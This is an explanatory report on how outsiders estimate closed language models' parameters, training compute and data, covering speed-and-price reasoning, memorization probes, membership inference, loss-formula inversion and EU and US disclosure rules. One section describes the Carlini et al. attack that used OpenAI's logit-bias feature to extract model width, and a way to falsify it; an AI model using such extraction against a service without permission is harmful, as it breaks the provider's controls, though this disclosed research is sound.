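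The list is still useful for questions that don't need a precise figure, such as whether OpenAI has trained models above 10^25 FLOP. It is much less useful for estimating how fast compute at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is growing, because the newest data points matter most and are the least reliable.

### Estimating size from speed and price

Outsiders can also learn something about a closed model's size by using it. To write a token, a chip must read the parameters that the token needs from its memory, which can deliver only a limited number of bytes a second. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes. That is about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, or about 26.7 trillion for eight H100s together.

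Suppose an eight-chip server writes 100 tokens a second for a single user. It can't be reading more than 267 gigabytes for each token. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the model has at most about 133 billion active parameters. In general,

active parameters ≤ memory speed ÷ (bytes per parameter × tokens per second).

This gives only a maximum. A fast service can't be running an enormous model on ordinary hardware, but a slow one might be running a small model cheaply. The maximum can also be far too high. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could in theory write 3,047 tokens a second with the open-weight model GLM-5, which reads about 21 gigabytes of parameters per token. If the server wrote only 100 tokens a second, the formula would allow for a model that reads about 30 times as much per token.

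In December 2024, Erdil tried to make a closer estimate by considering speed and price together. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charging $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of running costs to calculate how fast and cheaply OpenAI could serve GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on rented H200 chips. The version that best matched GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters in total, but thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at 60 tokens a second and cost $15.

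Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has never published. Any error in that figure would cause a proportional error in the estimate for GPT-4o. Erdil also compared GPT-4o with scaled-down copies of GPT-4, so the comparison would be inaccurate if GPT-4o has a different ratio of total to active parameters.

Erdil's 2025 paper gives a fuller account of speed. Spreading a model over many chips leaves each with fewer parameters to read, but the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer. He found that the delays from these exchanges, more than memory speed, are the main limit for large services. In a simplified version of his mathematical model, the time per token for a dense AI model grows with the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, this predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and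 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, consistent with what the leading hosts achieved.

The rule predicts speed well when the size is known, but using it to infer size from speed magnifies errors, because the inferred size depends on the square of the speed. If an estimate of how fast a service could run is off by a factor of two, the estimate of the model's size will be off by a factor of four.

### Why the inference is weak

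Companies process many users' requests together, which is called batching. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch, so the requests share the reading time. In Erdil's simplest case, a dense model on a single chip, an H100 using 16-bit numbers can handle about 300 requests in the time it takes to read the parameters once. With a full batch, each token costs about a 300th as much as it would for a single user and arrives just as quickly. An outsider who doesn't know the batch size therefore can't calculate the amount of computation from the price.

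Batching also changes which parameters limit speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32 and the choices are random, the chips read 3% of the experts for a single request, about 64% for a batch of 32 requests, and 98% for a batch of 128. The speed of a busy service is therefore better evidence of total parameters than of active ones. An outsider who uses it to estimate active parameters could be wrong by a factor of 18 for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

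Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which leaves less data to read. In the eight-chip server example, one byte per parameter would raise the maximum from 133 billion active parameters to 267 billion, and half a byte to 533 billion. Companies rarely announce which format they use to run a closed model.

With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it produces three tokens each time it reads its parameters, so it could be three times as large as the formula allows.

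Profit margins affect only the price. Erdil estimated that the company with the fastest service for Llama 3 on Nvidia chips charged less than twice the rental cost of those chips. Competition keeps that price down because any company can host Llama 3. Only OpenAI and its partners can sell GPT-4o, so its price could be many times the cost of running it, or below that cost if OpenAI wanted to win customers.

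Open-weight models show how much these things matter, because their sizes are public. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the services that different companies offered for the same models in late 2025. Neither total nor active parameters were enough to explain the prices. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave about 90% higher average speed than going directly to DeepSeek. Someone applying the square-root rule to both speeds would conclude that one model was 3.6 times the size of the other. (Li and colleagues couldn't confirm that every host ran exactly the same weights, and some may have used compressed versions. An outsider timing a closed model has the same problem.)

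More recent timing tests have revealed more about a model's design than its size. Epoch AI measured how long models from 2026 take to begin answering as the prompt gets longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the delay grew faster than the length of the prompt, which suggests that comparing every token with every other takes up much of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 behaved very differently. These results don't give a parameter count for any of the models. OpenAI charges extra for long prompts and Anthropic doesn't, but Epoch AI cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect costs.

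### Estimates for the closed models of 2026

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either no developer had used more compute for a single model in the following year, or one had and Epoch AI didn't have enough information to list it. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without a compute figure, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction directly.

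Outsiders know more about the companies' total computing power. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimates are 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, with a wider interval for Google because it's unclear how the company divides its chips.

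These figures give a rough upper limit on the compute used to train a single model. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. If it had put half of its year-end capacity into one run for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The real figure for any one model was probably far lower, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The upper limit has risen in 2026 as OpenAI has bought more capacity.

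Estimates of size are more speculative. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) infers size from how many obscure facts a model can recall. It estimates that the largest closed model it covers has roughly 5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of about 3.2 times in either direction. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, guesses sizes from the memory of the machines that companies are likely to use. For example, a rack of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips has 6 terabytes of memory, so Claude Opus 4 "might be" a model with 3 trillion parameters. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 might have 300 to 900 billion and Anthropic's Mythos 10 trillion. A model has to fit in the memory of the machines that run it, but it doesn't have to fill that memory, and the choice of machine is itself a guess.

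Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty about training compute, because closed developers don't disclose how much compute they use for it. If pretraining took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the total, the total would be 2.0 × 10^26. If it made up half, the total would be 3.6 × 10^26. An estimate based only on the parameter count and the number of pretraining tokens would be 1.8 × 10^26 in both cases.

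The hardware method can include reinforcement learning if the chip-hours cover it, but the usual utilisation figure may then be too high. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, and chips often have to wait for memory during generation. Suppose the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s spent 60 days on pretraining at 35% utilisation and 30 days on reinforcement learning at 15%. The total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who assumed 35% throughout would estimate 2.7 × 10^26, and one who counted only the pretraining tokens would estimate 1.8 × 10^26.

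## Experiments that recover hidden facts from model outputs and weights

Speed, price and electricity use are only indirect evidence of a model's size, because they also depend on how a company runs the model. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the models themselves. In 2024 two teams measured one dimension of closed OpenAI models through the company's public interface, and OpenAI then changed the interface. Newer methods estimate parameter counts from what a model has memorized. Their estimates are usually within a factor of two or three for models of known size, but differ widely for closed models. Other tests can show that a particular text was probably in the training data. Outsiders can estimate the total number of training tokens, and so training compute, only with a formula that turns small errors into very large ones.

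### Measuring a model's width through its API

To generate each token, a language model first converts the preceding text into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. It then multiplies this list by a matrix of parameters to score every token in its vocabulary, which is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

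The scores therefore can't vary freely. For example, a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens might have a grid that makes the third score the sum of the first two. It could produce the scores (1, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 5) but never (1, 2, 7). Whatever the prompt, its scores would stay on a plane within a three-dimensional space. Similarly, the scores of a model with width h stay within an h-dimensional part of a space that has one dimension for every token.

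An outsider can use this to find the model's width, h, by collecting the scores from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where W is the model's grid and H holds the n hidden lists. W has only h columns, so the rank of Q (the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others) can't exceed h. If the prompts are varied, the rank grows as prompts are added until it reaches h, and using more than h prompts shows where it stops.

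Computers round their numbers, so in practice the extra columns are never perfect combinations of the others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the point where the variation in each new direction drops sharply. For five of the six open models they tested, the result was within one dimension of the true width, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA. For GPT-2 Small they got 757, and found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

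OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time until those tokens appeared in the top five, then subtracted what they had added. At four scores per query, scoring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries. To find only the model's width, they needed scores for slightly more tokens than the width.

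With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were exactly right. Outsiders rarely get such a check on an estimate for a closed model.

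At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same property in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They published the kind of figure that OpenAI had asked the other team to keep private. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the estimate.

A model's width alone doesn't determine its parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the count for a dense model as 12 × layers × width². A width of 4,096 means roughly 200 million parameters per layer, so a model with 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion and one with 64 layers about 12.9 billion. A mixture-of-experts model could have many times more, because adding experts doesn't change the width. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer.

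The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. One of their suggested defences, stopping customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, makes the method about ten times as expensive. OpenAI has also retired ada, babbage and babbage-002. The results are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that outsiders could once measure a closed model exactly and that the developer could make this harder by changing a setting.

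A developer could also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding meaningless dimensions that did not noticeably change its predictions.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's top 20 output scores can be enough to predict, better than chance, details that nobody asked the model about. This leak is a privacy problem, but it does not provide a new way to measure the model's size.

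### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model has to store any fact that it can't work out. For example, storing the year a small museum opened takes about nine bits if the only clue is that it lies between 1500 and 2025. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, cites experiments in which language models stored about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At four bits per parameter, a model that could recall a billion such dates would need at least 2.25 billion parameters.

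Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, many of them about founding years or the work of little-known computer scientists, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. He fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the parameter count for 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the share of correct answers.

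Epoch AI's estimates from ordinary benchmarks are less reliable because newer models get higher scores from the same resources. Li found that models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. On his own questions, they gained about 0.1 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Recent models seem to reason better than older ones of the same size without remembering more obscure facts. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, so Li's method complements estimates based on the arithmetic per token.

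To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the estimates within a factor of two and 86% within three. In the worst cases, the method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

The slope of the line makes the estimates sensitive to anything that changes a score. Ten percentage points correspond to a factor of 4.3 in size, so a model that loses ten points by declining to answer questions it knows will be estimated at less than a quarter of its true size. This may have happened with Anthropic's models, whose estimates without extended reasoning fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more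 frequent refusals, not smaller models, and treats the figures as lower bounds.

Estimates for the largest closed models also depend on how the questions are scored. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers posting as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code replaced negative scores for a difficulty level with zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly, and distorted the line used to estimate the sizes of large ones. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

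Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 from ten combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He added that the method "currently [...] cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range reflects how far models scatter around the line under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty from the choice of rule. Several rules fit the open-weight models about equally well but give different estimates for GPT-5.5, so a good fit can't show which rule to use. Very few of the open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, so for the largest closed models Li is extending the line beyond most of his data.

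Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested memory for famous texts instead. He took 37 works that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens to continue by one word. The test takes 123,000 prompts per model. He condensed the results into a single number, z, and fitted a curve to 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

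size in billions of parameters ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When he left each model out and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two.

Mixtures of experts were harder to estimate, so Nikolić reported only a minimum size for them, using whichever was larger of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperformed. The minimum was valid for all 16 open-weight mixtures he tried, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, it was 111 billion. In his own results, the curve gave 302 billion for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion, although he argues that it can't overestimate a mixture's total size. The minimum for that model was valid only because the estimate was halved.

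He then applied the method to 21 closed models. The estimated minimum size was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. For 16 of the 21, the minimum came from the comparison with dense models, and it could not exceed 405 billion because that was the size of the largest dense model he had. The method works only on models whose reasoning can be switched off, which ruled out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro. A developer could defeat it by training a model to forget the famous texts.

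GPT-4o shows how far apart the different approaches are:

| Evidence | Estimated parameters of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | About 200 billion |
| Obscure facts, first version of Li's paper | 720 billion |
| Obscure facts, revised version | About 390 billion |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | At least 111 billion |

(The third figure comes from applying Li's revised line to GPT-4o's score of 65.4%.) These estimates are compatible within their error ranges, but together the ranges span about 100 billion to over a trillion.

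The two memory tests disagree on which models are larger. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, more than he estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. Refusals, training data and design may explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell which order is right without the companies' records.

### What the weights don't show about size

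Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but the count describes only the released model. Its developer may have distilled it from a larger, unreleased model. If a 30-billion-parameter model were distilled from one with 2 trillion parameters, the downloadable files would contain 30 billion parameters and no record of the larger model's size. A 6ND estimate for the smaller model would leave out the compute used to train the larger one and to generate the outputs used for distillation.

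Memory tests probably wouldn't reveal the teacher's size either. In the comments on *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, one reader asked whether learning from a teacher model might make a small model look larger than it is. Another expected it wouldn't, because the small model has no extra room for facts, but both thought it worth testing.

Shared mistakes can be evidence that two models are related. For each pair of models, Li took obscure questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often their wrong answers matched. The rate was 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and zero for typical pairs from different companies. ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, matched GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba 36% to 50% of the time. Li thinks Baidu may have trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs.

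Many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, and Li calls the results for individual pairs within a model family suggestive, not conclusive. Two models could also share mistakes because they were trained on the same web pages. Even proof that one model was trained on another's outputs would not reveal the teacher model's parameter count or how much compute its developer used.

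### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means testing whether a model was trained on a particular text. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it sees, so the simplest test compares how well the model predicts one article with how well it predicts similar ones. If it predicts that article much better, it may have trained on it. A common measure of the test's accuracy, AUC, is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

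Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they could check the results. In most settings the methods barely did better than guessing.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons. Developers train large language models on huge datasets and pass over the data only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data can also overlap with texts inside it. For example, the data may leave out a news article but include pages that quote most of it, so a model could predict the article well without having trained on the article itself.

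Stronger tests do better but take a lot of compute. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used LiRA, which compares a model with many reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. It tested models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using a dataset of more than 20 billion tokens. The tests worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, which means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, they would rank the two correctly less than 70% of the time.

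An outsider couldn't repeat this for a frontier model. Even one reference model of similar size would cost about as much to train as the original, and the outsider would need to know the original's design and most of its data. Smaller reference models would be cheaper, but they might memorise different data.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference can work on large language models if it combines evidence from many documents. If training on a document shifted its score by a tenth of the standard deviation between documents, nobody could detect the shift in one document, but the average over 1,000 independent documents would shift by about three standard errors. The approach therefore suits a publisher with a large archive better than the author of a single essay.

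The comparison texts must be similar to the ones under test, which is hard to arrange. If the publisher compares old articles with new ones, for example, the test may detect differences in date or style unrelated to training. Puerto and colleagues blame flawed comparisons for many earlier claims of success.

Extraction provides more convincing evidence. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it continues word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of an unusual text by chance, so a match shows that it trained on those words, though they may have come from a website that copied the original.

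Extraction works best for texts that appear many times in the training data. In Nikolić's experiment, larger models were generally better at continuing famous books, which have many copies on the web. A tester might be unable to extract any of a report that appeared once on an obscure website. Failure to extract a text therefore doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, especially since developers can train a model to refuse to reproduce long passages.

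### Why these tests can't measure the whole dataset

All of these methods start with a text the tester already has. To estimate the size of a dataset, the tester would have to sample from everything the developer might have used, including private licensed collections, customers' conversations and text generated by other models. Outsiders have no list of these sources and cannot access most of them.

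A sample from a public web archive could at best show how much of that archive the developer used, and only with a better test. Suppose a test flags 50% of the texts that a model trained on and 30% of those it didn't. If the developer used a tenth of the archive, the test would flag 32% of the sample. But if the test actually flagged 32% of the texts that the model didn't train on, the result would be the same for a developer that had used none of the archive. The tester would need to know the error rates very precisely, and measuring them would require texts known to be outside the training data.

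Even a complete list of the texts wouldn't give the number of training tokens, because a developer can train on the same texts many times.

With the weights, researchers can sometimes recover the proportions of different kinds of training data. *WARP* (2026) does this by analysing how training changed the weights of BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small models from 2018 and 2019. Its best estimates of each category's share were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2 Small. These errors were 35% and 30% lower, respectively, than those of the best method it was compared with. Because *WARP* estimates only proportions, it can't distinguish a dataset of 300 billion tokens from one of 10 trillion with the same mix.

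*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a language model asked to interpret another model's weights may name a well-known public dataset without inferring it from the weights. Such a guess can be correct, so researchers have to rule out guessing before they treat the answer as forensic evidence.

### Working back from loss to training tokens

For an open-weight model, the parameter count is public, so an outsider needs only the number of training tokens to estimate compute with 6ND. A formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper seems to offer a way to find it. The formula predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

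L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D training tokens. DeepMind found the constants by fitting the formula to its own training runs. An outsider who knows N and has measured L can rearrange it:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

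DeepMind's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937 (with rounding).

Only the last term, 0.163, depends on the number of tokens. If the outsider measured a loss 0.02 too high, about 1% of the total, the term would appear to be 0.183 and the formula would give 0.93 trillion tokens. If the measured loss were 0.02 too low, the formula would give 2.23 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.4.

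The constants are also in doubt. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. This was partly because DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. DeepMind's fitting software had also stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed.

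This explains a disagreement about how to divide compute between parameters and data. The faulty fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, which is the source of the Chinchilla paper's figure of 12 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model. The refitted formula implies about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The inversion is less reliable with these constants because limited data accounts for less of the loss. For Chinchilla, the data term is only 0.075, so an error of 0.02 is a larger share of it. The estimated range becomes 0.73 to 3.26 trillion tokens, a factor of 4.4. Using 6ND, this range corresponds to 3.1 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

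The problem is much worse for recent models, which train on far more text for their size. The table adds a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was:

| True training tokens | Constants | Estimate if loss is 0.02 too high | Estimate if loss is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | Original | 0.93 trillion | 2.23 trillion |
| 1.4 trillion | Refitted | 0.73 trillion | 3.26 trillion |
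| 15 trillion | Original | 7.0 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 15 trillion | Refitted | 3.9 trillion | 233 trillion |

In the refitted formula, limited data accounts for only 0.032 of the loss after 15 trillion tokens. If the measured loss were too low by more than that, the formula would give no answer, because the loss would be lower than the formula allows even with unlimited data.

An error of 0.02 is also optimistic, because rounding DeepMind's constants alone changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla by 0.016. Using the refitted constants instead of the published ones has a larger effect. For a measured loss of 1.974, it raises the estimate from 0.67 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E alone at 0.03, although errors in the other constants may partly cancel it.

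*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up well. That doesn't make the inversion reliable, because the advice depends on how the two penalties compare as a model grows, while estimating D requires the exact loss of one model. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such formulas, found that seemingly minor choices about training, measurement and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions.

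The formula is also least reliable for large models. DeepMind fitted it to runs with at most 500 billion tokens, so even Chinchilla lies outside that range. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it.

Measuring the right loss is also a problem. DeepMind's constants apply to its own mixture of text and way of dividing words into tokens. Another developer's model could have a different loss on the same passage because it splits the words differently or trained on more text of that kind. An outsider would have to refit the constants using models trained the same way as that model, which requires the data details that developers withhold.

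Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change how a model predicts ordinary text, so its loss no longer reflects pretraining alone. Some developers release only the finished model, and outsiders usually can't measure the loss of a model available only through an API.

No published test appears to have estimated a frontier model's training compute directly from its weights. Even for small models, the closest experiments recover other facts, such as the data proportions recovered in *WARP*. Nobody knows whether a compute estimate made from weights would be off by a factor of two or a factor of a hundred. Researchers could measure the error using Apertus and DeepSeek-V3, which both have downloadable weights and published token counts, by making an estimate from the weights alone and then comparing it with the published figures.

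## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

A regulator can order a developer to state a closed model's size, which outsiders have to infer from the model's prices or how accurately it answers factual questions. Reporting requirements in the European Union's AI Act cover parameter counts, the amount of training data and training compute, while those in American state laws and China's rules for generative AI cover data at most. The EU regulator receives precise figures only if it asks for them, and published accounts of its first requests don't mention these figures.

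The table compares the main rules. "Trigger only" means that a law applies above a certain amount of compute but doesn't require the developer to state how much it used.

| Rule | Parameters | Data | Compute | Who receives the answer | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation, version for the AI Office | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | AI Office, on request | AI Office |
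| EU documentation, version for national authorities | One of eight ranges | One significant figure | Order of magnitude | National authorities, through the AI Office | AI Office |
| EU documentation, version for companies building on the model | One of eight ranges | No | No | Those companies, without a request | AI Office, for example after a complaint |
| EU notification | No | No | Whether it reaches 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | AI Office |
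| EU public summary | No | One of three ranges | No | Everyone | AI Office |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | No | No | Trigger only, at 10^26 | Federal government | Nobody now |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Trigger only, at 10^26 | The public and a state office, for safety documents | State attorney general |
| California AB 2013 | No | General range | No | Everyone | No body named in the law |
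| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Trigger only | The public and the state, for safety documents | State authorities |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | No | Yes, precision not set | No | Regulators, during inspections | Regulators |

### The EU's technical documentation

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must record, including the number of parameters, the number of data points and the computational resources used for training. It doesn't set a level of precision, but a voluntary code of practice does. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form* for developers to fill in, with separate boxes for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), national authorities and companies that build products on the model.

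The AI Office gets the most detail. Developers must give it the total parameter count, the size of the training data and the training compute to at least two significant figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index accepts one significant figure. On the form, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP means between 0.995 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^25, a much narrower range than the index allows.

Developers also report training time in "hardware days", so the AI Office can check whether the chips could have performed the reported compute. The form's sample answers only illustrate the format, but they can be used to show how this check works. They list 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chip and 200,000 on the H100. At top speed, the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. The sample answer for compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require the chips to run at 86% of their top speed, while 30% to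 50% is typical. If a developer filed those numbers for one training run, the AI Office would have good reason to question them.

A check with the 6ND formula is harder because the form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. The AI Office could divide the compute by six times the number of training tokens to get an implied active count, and judge whether that is plausible given the total. But the data field covers the size of the dataset, and a developer may train on the same data many times. The AI Office would have to find the number of passes in the developer's written description of training, for which the form recommends 400 words.

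National authorities get rounder figures. They receive training compute only as an order of magnitude, so models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP would look the same. Companies building on the model learn only which of eight size ranges it falls in. The highest range is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would share it with a model ten times its size. A range would still help outsiders if a customer could publish it. Outside estimates for GPT-4o run from about 100 billion to over a trillion parameters, which covers three of the eight ranges.

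Developers must give their customers this range without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities receive their versions, which include the precise figures, only after the AI Office requests them. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items strictly necessary for the task.

Some developers have weaker duties or none yet:

- **Companies that haven't signed.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still keep the documentation that Annex XI requires, but they haven't agreed to the form's rounding rules.
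- **Open-source models.** Those that meet the legal conditions are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes at 10^25 FLOP. Apertus, at 6.74 × 10^24, is below that line. Its developers published the figures anyway.
- **Older models.** Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line. xAI released Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, a few weeks before the cutoff.

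A developer must also notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or when it knows that the model will. The European Commission explains that this threshold, which is set in the AI Act, is meant to capture the most advanced models. The notification is most informative for a model whose compute is close to the threshold. For a flagship model from OpenAI or Google, it would confirm what Epoch AI already believes, that the model is above the threshold.

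### The public summaries

Developers, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of training content by the time the model reaches the EU market. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission decided not to require the exact mix of data sources, and it asks for the amount of each kind of data only in "three very broad ranges", according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

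The top range for text is too broad to distinguish frontier models from some much smaller ones. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, compared 11 of them and found six in the top range (more than 10 trillion tokens), five in the middle range and none in the lowest. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in the top range, but so is SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 took in 2020.

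The ranges also can't show whether a dataset in the top range has grown. OpenAI selected that range for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so its dataset could have stayed the same size or grown tenfold.

The summaries should reveal more about sources. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. OpenAI's summary for Astra describes types of site but names no domains. OpenAI may be relying on the explanatory notice, which calls for the list "in a summarised narrative form", although a footnote to the same passage specifies domain names such as "example.com". The Commission could settle this by saying which reading it will enforce.

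Asked whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No" and wrote that it enters "broad partnerships" that may include access to unpublished content. It ticked text, images, audio and video as the kinds of content involved.

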